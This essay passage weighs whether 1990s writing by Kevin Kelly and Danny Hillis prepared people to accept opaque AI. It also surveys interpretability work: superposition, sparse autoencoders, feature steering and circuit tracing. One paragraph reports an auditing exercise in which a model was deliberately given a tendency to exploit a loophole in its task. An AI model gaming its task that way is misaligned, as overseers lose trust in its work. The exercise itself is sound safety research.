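Kelly wouldn't fit into this table, because he praised machines for escaping control. But he and Amodei agree on half of the precept in practice. Neither expects people to design an intelligent machine part by part from an understanding of intelligence, and Anthropic makes its models by training them. They disagree about whether the resulting surprises are welcome.

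### Does selling a model give permission?

Anthropic sells models whose workings Amodei says nobody understands, so he permits their use, whatever he feels about it. He can do this without contradicting himself, just as a hospital may use a scanner it knows to be unreliable while it waits for a better one. But regret makes a practical difference only if it leads to a condition, such as a test the scanner must pass or a date by which the hospital will replace it.

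Amodei goes some way towards making understanding a condition of using AI. He thinks AI systems could soon match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and finds it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. He expects examining a model's insides to become an important part of testing the most capable models. He also set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

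However, Amodei doesn't promise in the essay that Anthropic will hold a model back if it misses the goal. He thinks it is too early for governments to mandate such examinations, because nobody yet knows what a law should require, and he asks only that companies disclose their safety practices. He writes of AI that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", and he doubts that AI companies could slow down together, given how much money is at stake.

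He may be right that other companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped. That is a reason to give permission, but he is no less responsible for having given it. Yudkowsky and Soares start from a similar metaphor but refuse permission for the most powerful systems, so opacity alone doesn't determine whether to allow them. They disagree with him about how dangerous such systems would be and whether anyone could stop them from being built.

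Opaque models have become normal for only some tasks. The law prohibits some uses that companies would accept. Amodei says that lenders can't use these models for mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation. He adds that many businesses avoid them for financial and safety-critical work because even a few mistakes could be very harmful.

### What researchers can now explain

Interpretability researchers began with networks for images and found some units that were easy to understand. One unit received signals from units that detected wheels, and it responded to cars by detecting wheels underneath the rest of the car. When Amodei and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they found that most units responded to unrelated words and ideas.

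They attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination. Here is a tiny example with two units and three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 1 | 0 |
| Bridges | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Doubt | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A researcher who looks only at unit 1 can't tell bridges from doubt, because it gives −0.5 for both. The two units together distinguish all three concepts. However, a text about both bridges and doubt would produce −1 and 0, which looks like the opposite of music. The arrangement can still work if most concepts seldom occur together.

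In a real model, nobody knows the combinations in advance. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's activity from a large set of possible "features". Its training penalises inaccurate copies and the use of many features at once, so, like Rudin's rule lists, it penalises complexity. The few features it uses for any one text are often recognisable to people. Anthropic's researchers found features for hedging or hesitating and for kinds of music that express discontent.

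They could also change what the model did by strengthening a feature. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a label alone because it shows that the feature affects the model's answers.

More recently, researchers have traced how features work together. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activates a feature for Dallas, which triggers one for Texas. "Texas" and "capital" together then trigger "Austin". So the model reaches the answer in two steps rather than simply recalling a sentence about Dallas. The same kind of research found that a model writing poetry plans its rhymes ahead.

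These accounts meet the standard Crutchfield and colleagues set with their evolved automaton, because they identify units larger than the individual numbers and explain what each contributes. But they cover only a small part of the model. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3%. In April 2025 his researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected there to be millions. Later that year, OpenAI's researchers explained one small task more completely, but only in a small model they had trained to be easy to read.

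Anthropic has also tested whether such knowledge helps to find faults. One team gave a model a bad tendency, such as exploiting a loophole in its task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. But they knew there was a fault to find. An engineer who examines a new model and finds nothing can't yet tell whether it is safe or has a fault among the features that nobody has identified.

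Amodei was willing to bet that researchers would be able to reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. He also thought the "country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

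## Is there evidence that the 1990s writing influenced later AI?

There is some evidence of influence, but most of it is not about opacity. Kelly's book influenced the makers of China's most popular app and at least one researcher in artificial life. Evidence that Kelly or Hillis made anyone willing to use an opaque model is much harder to find.

Similar wording doesn't prove influence. Olah's phrase about growing AI sounds like Kelly, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the same metaphor in September 2026. 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese news article about his essay, reports his view that modern AI grows in a soil of computation and doesn't come from a blueprint. But people use the growth metaphor without having read Kelly, as when they talk about growing a business. According to the article, Pachocki attributes AI's rapid progress mainly to developers using more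 computing power, which fits a common cause better than a literary influence.

Showing influence requires a route from the earlier writing to the later attitude. A route is *documented* if someone has said what they took from the writing, *plausible* if there was contact but nobody has shown what came of it, *absent* if evidence that ought to exist is missing, and *open* if nobody has settled the question either way. Even when a route is documented, people may have taken something from the writing other than acceptance of AI that no one understands.

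### Kelly's account of his own influence

In *Still Out of Control* (Kelly, 2021), an essay he revised in May 2026, Kelly looks back on *Out of Control*. He calls neural networks "a perfect example of all the things I wrote about" and thinks the book "played a part" in making ideas such as emergence widely accepted. But he also says that Americans ignored it when it appeared and had forgotten it by the time the internet was growing rapidly.

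Both statements can be true if the book found its readers late or abroad, and Kelly says it did both. It now sells more copies than when it first came out. He says this is because "people have been educated to appreciate emergence" and other authors have since written about the same ideas. If he is right, the book, at least in America, benefited from the change in attitude more than it contributed to it. Anyone who bought it in 2026 out of curiosity about chatbots did so too late to have helped make chatbots acceptable.

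"Ignored" is also too strong a word for the reception of *Out of Control*. In 1994 Publishers Weekly's review called the book a "mind-expanding exploration", and The Independent's *Formication in the new world* was also enthusiastic in Britain. According to the historian Fred Turner, cited in MDWiki's *Out of Control (Kelly book)*, the book got few reviews at first, but people reviewed and cited it extensively over the next several years. Mitchell's hostile review came out during that period.

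However, MDWiki also cites Turner as saying that reviewers often discussed the hive mind as a metaphor for the "New Economy", the 1990s idea that computer networks had changed the rules of business. Many of the book's American readers therefore seem to have been thinking about companies. A manager could learn from Kelly to give her staff more freedom without forming any opinion about neural networks.

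The phrase "a perfect example" deserves some suspicion because Kelly wrote it long after the event. It was already in his 2021 text, before ChatGPT came out, so he didn't add it to profit from chatbots. But he also wrote there that his ideas were at the heart of the internet, "and especially to crypto". By 2026 he had replaced this with "the heart of modernity" and named AIs among the new systems his book could help people build. If a theory fits websites, cryptocurrencies and language models equally well, it probably explains little about any of them.

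In 1994 Kelly expected more from a different technology, artificial evolution. His own summary of *Out of Control* says it will be the most potent force in technology, and he admits that the book mentioned neural networks only briefly.

Neural networks also fit his theory imperfectly. Like the parts of his swarm systems, the units in a finished network act without orders. During training, though, the computer adjusts every weight to reduce a single measure of error that the developers have defined, and a bee colony has no such measure. Neural networks are therefore a good example of emergence, but they don't show that a system can work without anyone directing it.

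*Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* (Toohey, 2026) goes further than Kelly and presents language models as proof that bottom-up systems work. One success can't prove that, particularly since Kelly calls deep learning the only major breakthrough in these fields for decades. Kelly says researchers still have no working measure of complexity and still don't know how to make an evolutionary system improve the way it evolves.

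Kelly now regrets the book's title as well. He says in the revised essay that the book was less about losing control than about "a new kind of para-control", meaning decentralised power from the bottom up. He also says he has nothing to retract, although in 1994 he wrote that letting go was the only way to win. This change brings him closer to today's AI developers, who don't usually promote their products as being out of control.

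### Technology that no single person understands

In his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*, Kelly described three possible futures. Most technology might stay simple because simple things work. Complexity might level off while some other quality took its place. Or the most complex things that people use every day might go "beyond any single person's comprehension". He bet on the first and thought the third only remotely possible.

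The writer Jeannette Cooperman asked him by email whether he still held to that bet. His whole reply, as printed in *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* (Cooperman, 2023), was "These days I think we are moving towards #3."

Kelly gave no reason in his reply, but it came about five months after ChatGPT's release. If the new chatbots changed his mind, he reacted much as he did in 2008, when he adjusted his philosophy to fit products Google already had.

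The earlier bet also slightly weakens the claim that Kelly anticipated later AI. In 1994 he predicted that nobody would understand the evolved software that flew Hillis's plane. He could still have thought in 2010 that such machines would be rare. If so, he foresaw that opaque machines would exist, but not that hundreds of millions of people would use them every day.

His third future isn't quite opacity, either. No single person understands everything about an airliner, but its engineers can explain the parts they designed, such as the engines or the brakes, and together they could answer almost any question about how the plane works. The makers of a large language model, even together, couldn't answer most questions about how it reached an answer.

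### Hillis's comparison with neural networks

In his 2016 interview with Web of Stories, Hillis linked his evolved sorting programs to neural networks. He said that people know in principle how a network recognises objects but would be "hard-put to explain" how it recognises any particular one.

Hillis pointed out a resemblance but didn't claim any influence. He introduced evolution as something he would like to do differently from other people. His example was a program that played Go. Humans had adjusted the number of layers and training examples, and the computer had learned the rest. Hillis wanted to use evolution to make those adjustments too. If his methods from the 1990s had shaped the field, he would have had less reason to recommend them as an alternative in 2016.

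In another part of the interview, Web of Stories' *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*, Hillis attributed the success of neural networks to their size instead. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had imagined training such networks, and his teacher Marvin Minsky had built electronic neurons out of vacuum tubes, but the networks were far too small. Hillis built the Connection Machine partly to make larger ones possible. He thinks it allowed perhaps 10,000 times as many neurons, but that networks still needed to be a thousand to a million times larger.

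If computers double in power every 18 months, that is a delay of 15 to 30 years. Hillis was building his machine in the mid-1980s, so big enough networks should have arrived between about 2000 and 2015. The ImageNet result of 2012 falls inside this range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak confirmation.

Hillis exaggerates when he says that the old algorithms worked almost unchanged and "just required more neurons". Hinton's survey from the late 1980s described several of the training procedures as recent. But even if greater computing power was only part of the explanation, it affected everyone who trained neural networks, whether or not they had read the 1990s writing.

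### From the Connection Machine to Nvidia

Hillis may have influenced AI more through his computers than through his essays. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in December 2024, in a conversation that Kelly joined, that AI had needed big, fast parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once. Many experts thought such machines were a dead end because of Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job has to be done in sequence, *N* processors can speed it up only by a factor of

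1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 minutes and 5 of those minutes can't be split among processors. With a thousand processors, the other 95 minutes shrink to about six seconds, but the 5 minutes remain. The whole job runs less than 20 times faster, so most of the thousand processors are a waste of money.

In *Legendary Inventor Danny Hillis (Plus Kevin Kelly)* (Ferriss), Hillis says that he couldn't find the flaw in this argument at the time. He trusted parallel computing anyway because the brain evidently works that way, with parts much slower than transistors. He later saw that the law assumes people will keep working on problems of the same size. If they make the shareable part of the job a thousand times larger, a thousand processors finish in 100 minutes, about 950 times faster than the 95,005 minutes one processor would need. Large neural networks suit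 parallel computers because much of their training consists of multiplications that different processors can do at the same time.

Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, built some of the world's fastest computers but never became a good business, and it closed. He says that someone who worked for one of its chip suppliers then used very similar chips for video games, and that this person's company, Nvidia, took thirty years to do what Thinking Machines had set out to do.

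This makes it plausible that Hillis's work contributed to the hardware behind modern AI. But this is his own account, and similar chips could have been designed independently. This influence would also have little to do with evolved programs, since Nvidia could sell chips to gamers without persuading them to accept programs that no one understands. The winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest trained their network on two graphics cards of the kind sold to gamers.

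Hillis predicted something like language models, but nothing in his account suggests that their developers got the idea from him. He told Ferriss that developers have built roughly the substrate for human knowledge that he imagined in 1988, and called the result "human intelligence on an artificial substrate". He admitted that before the web he hadn't known where the human culture to fill it would come from, but his prediction was still a good one.

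His general view of invention also suggests that individuals have little influence. He thinks society first has to create the conditions, and the inventor then contributes only a small part by putting the existing pieces together. On that view, cheap parallel chips and huge amounts of text would have led somebody to large neural networks even if nobody had written about evolved machines in the 1990s.

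### Readers in China

The best-documented case of influence is in China. *The China Tech Canon* (Wang), an essay on what Chinese technology founders read, says that Zhang Xiaolong, the creator of WeChat, made Kelly's *Out of Control* required reading at Tencent, which owns WeChat. Product managers carried the book around "like scripture", and Zhang told them that anyone in their job who hadn't read it had an incomplete knowledge structure.

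According to CompassList's *Allen Zhang*, Zhang's programmers had to read *Out of Control* and a biography of Steve Jobs. It describes WeChat's decentralised design as influenced by Kelly. Any person or company could open an account and send messages to subscribers, and outside developers could write "mini programs" that ran inside the app. There were a million mini programs by June 2018.

Decentralisation isn't the lesson that would matter for opaque AI. It let more people write mini programs for WeChat, but these were ordinary software whose developers had written the code. Zhang also kept control of WeChat itself, and CompassList says that for years nobody added a function without his approval. He seems to have taken the decentralisation from Kelly and the perfectionism from Jobs. The original idea came from neither, since he proposed the app after reading about Kik, a messaging service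 that Canadian students had developed.

An ordinary reader could take more than this from *Out of Control*. One reader's 2017 notes on the book include the idea that the only way to control intelligent machines is to give them freedom, which is close to Kelly's boldest claims. But the reader saves "Profound!" for the advice to build complicated things one working step at a time, which an engineer could follow while understanding every step. The reader's examples are WeChat and Facebook.

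The Chinese AI founders Wang mentions name books other than Kelly's. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI says that David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* shaped his thinking about large language models. Deutsch argues that progress depends on finding good explanations, which fits poorly with a willingness to do without them. Yu Kai of Horizon Robotics borrows from the investor Peter Thiel. Wang names only a few people, so other founders may well have learned from Kelly.

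Kelly is still famous in China. 上观新闻's *AI时代学什么？* (2026) calls him a Silicon Valley prophet in its headline and reports his speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, where he compared AI to an artificial alien life form. On his website he calls the book a best-seller in China, but in the newsletter version, *Still Out of Control* (Kelly, 2026), he says only that it became "a best-seller for me", which could mean it sold well by his standards.

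If the book had been a major cause of the acceptance of opaque AI, acceptance would probably have come first where the book was most popular. Wang describes Kelly's influence in America as niche, yet Google, an American company, was among the first to use neural networks in products on a large scale. This comparison is crude, because the United States also had more of the leading researchers and more money, but it doesn't support the claim that the book prepared people to accept opaque AI.

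### Researchers who worked in both fields

Some researchers moved from evolving programs to working in AI companies, and they could have brought their attitudes with them. Kenneth Stanley, for example, helped found Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought to create its AI laboratory, according to O'Reilly's *Kenneth Stanley*. In 2017 the International Society for Artificial Life gave his 2002 paper on a method called NEAT its award for outstanding paper of the decade.

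NEAT evolves the layout of a neural network as well as its weights. It starts with very small networks, and mutations occasionally add a unit or a connection. The computer gives each new connection a number. When two networks breed, it lines up the connections with the same numbers so that it doesn't mix up parts that do different jobs. Researchers can use NEAT to find good networks whether or not they care how those networks work.

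Stanley also invented novelty search, which comes closer to Kelly's ideas about control. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms reward candidates for getting nearer to a goal. In a maze, that can trap a robot in a dead end right beside the exit, because every way out first takes it further from the exit. Novelty search rewards the robot for ending up somewhere that earlier robots haven't been, so it eventually tries the long way round, even though it gets no reward for nearing the exit.

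Hillis decided what counted as sorted. A designer who uses novelty search sets no such goal and so has less control than Hillis did, but still decides what counts as new. A search without a goal can still be explained, as watching the robots fill the maze shows. The subtitle of the popular book that Stanley co-wrote, *The Myth of the Objective*, is a criticism of fixed goals, not of understanding.

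His move to Uber shows that the fields were linked and that some technical skill passed between them, but we don't know whether he also brought a tolerance for systems no one understands. The same is true of Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and David Ha, who have also worked on both evolutionary methods and neural networks, and of Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who has used artificial life to study how self-copying programs arise. Experience with evolved programs could also have made these researchers more cautious. Thompson's circuit often failed when he moved it to another chip, and seeing a result like that gives a researcher good reason to ask what a successful program is doing.

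The fields of evolutionary methods and neural networks also overlapped. Stanley wrote the NEAT paper with Risto Miikkulainen, who works on both. In O'Reilly's *Risto Miikkulainen*, he says that he finished his doctorate in 1990 and that his early work used neural networks to model language and memory. Kelly's book came out four years after he finished, so he didn't need Kelly to introduce him to neural networks. He built these models partly to understand language and memory, and has since returned to them to study schizophrenia and aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

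One researcher does say that Kelly influenced their work. Read This Twice, a website that collects book recommendations, quotes a message sent to Kelly in September 2019 about *Out of Control*: "Read it in grad school. Inspired my evolutionary robotics and artificial life research." Testimony like this could support the preparation claim, but the site doesn't name the sender, and the research was in fields that Kelly wrote about. The message shows that the book could draw a student into artificial life. For the book to have affected later AI through this student, they would also have had to influence people who trained large neural networks, or become one of them.

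### Citations and shared sources

If the landmark papers on deep learning and scaling cited Kelly, Hillis's essays or the artificial-life workshops, that would be stronger evidence of influence than a similar metaphor. Whether any of them do is an open question, and the reason for the citation would matter. Citing Hillis's sorting experiment for its method of evolving harder tests would show technical influence. To support the claim that the 1990s writing prepared people to accept AI that no one understands, a paper would have to cite Hillis as a reason for accepting a model that its authors couldn't explain. A lack of citations would prove as little as the fact that Breiman doesn't mention Kelly.

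A later researcher could make an argument that closely resembles Kelly's without having read him, because Kelly got many of his ideas from researchers. In *Kevin Kelly* (Ferriss), a 2023 interview, he says that *Out of Control* was basically about the Santa Fe Institute and grew out of a conference he attended at Los Alamos. He went there in the late 1980s and talked to all the scientists. A young researcher could have learned the same ideas from one of those scientists or their students.

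Stewart Brand, who had founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, wrote in an endorsement of *Out of Control* that Kelly was no longer just the best journalist on the subject but was "actively shaping" it. However, Brand was Kelly's friend, and publishers print endorsements to sell books. *Short works*, a review on a University of York user page, makes a more modest distinction. It says that many books by journalists are just "biographies" of an exciting field, whereas Kelly argues that people must give up their desire for control to benefit from swarm systems. So at least one reader noticed the part of the book that resembles later attitudes to AI.

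### What historians and critics add

Turner's 2006 book, *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, is about Brand, the network around his Whole Earth publications and the rise of digital utopianism. Kelly's memories suggest how close that network was. He told Ferriss that Brand brought Hillis to Sausalito, California, where Kelly was editing a magazine. In *Wired*, Kelly later published Hillis's proposal for a clock that would run for 10,000 years, and the three men have worked together on the clock and its foundation for almost thirty years.

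This is a documented route by which ideas could reach *Wired*'s readers. It also means that Hillis and Kelly aren't independent sources, so their praise of evolved software may be a single opinion shared between friends. The common-cause explanation therefore needs evidence of agreement outside this circle, such as at IBM, where Jelinek's group had begun to trust statistics in the 1970s.

Stefan Helmreich's 1998 study of artificial life researchers can help establish what they believed about the worlds they built, but it was published too early to show that those beliefs influenced the people who later trained large neural networks.

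Steven Best and Douglas Kellner criticised Kelly in a 1999 article on the politics of self-organising systems. According to MDWiki's summary, they objected that his position leaves readers with no critical approach to politics and social power. Suppose a company says that prices on its website emerge from millions of interactions and that no one controls them. The company still chose the software and keeps the profits. The criticism also applies to AI, because developers who say that a model grew can make their own decisions sound like natural events. But Best and Kellner were worried about what Kelly's language could excuse, and their worry isn't evidence that AI companies learned the excuse from him.

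### Could the promises have mattered anyway?

A book can influence a field even if its researchers never read it. The sociology of expectations studies how promises about a technology shape funding and attention. Suppose a magazine predicts that evolved software will soon fly planes, and an official who worries that his country will fall behind offers grants. Even if the software never flies anything, researchers will have described their work in terms of evolved software to get the money, and students will have chosen the subject because it has jobs.

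To apply this to opaque AI, a historian would have to find someone with money or authority who had encountered the promises of the 1990s and made a decision that would have gone differently without them. The decision would have to concern neural networks or the acceptance of opacity, so a grant for artificial life wouldn't be enough. Letters, grant applications or funding committee minutes could provide such evidence, but the popularity of *Wired* would not be sufficient on its own.

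Hillis's early career shows that the promise of thinking machines can attract funding. He wanted to build a parallel computer for AI, and DARPA gave him so much money that MIT became uneasy about how many people a graduate student was employing. But this happened about a decade before Kelly's book, and the money paid for hardware. The graphics cards that later proved so useful for AI owed more to demand for games than to any promise about thinking machines.

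Promises can also do harm, as Mitchell warned in her review of Kelly. And researchers who had never heard of artificial life had a reason to use models they couldn't explain, because models were ranked by score. So it is plausible that expectations influence later research in general, but whether they did in this case is an open question.

The evidence compares with the three explanations as follows:

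| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation claim | AI researchers name the 1990s writing as a reason for accepting opaque models, or repeat an argument that came from it | An anonymous researcher credits Kelly with inspiring work in artificial life; WeChat's team read him; Stanley moved from neuroevolution to an AI laboratory | WeChat's team learned decentralisation, not acceptance of opacity; whether Stanley or others brought that attitude with them is open, and so is the question of citations |
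| Anticipation claim | The earlier writers describe something like the later situation, while researchers accept opaque models for their own reasons | Hillis expected a substrate filled with human knowledge; researchers ranked programs by score before Kelly wrote | Kelly bet on artificial evolution and, in 2010, on technology staying mostly simple |
| Common-cause explanation | People with little contact reach similar attitudes when computing becomes cheap or hand-designed AI fails | Hillis says neural networks had to wait for larger parallel computers; IBM's speech group turned to statistics separately | Hillis and Kelly were in close contact; cheap computing explains why people could build opaque models better than why they were content to use them |
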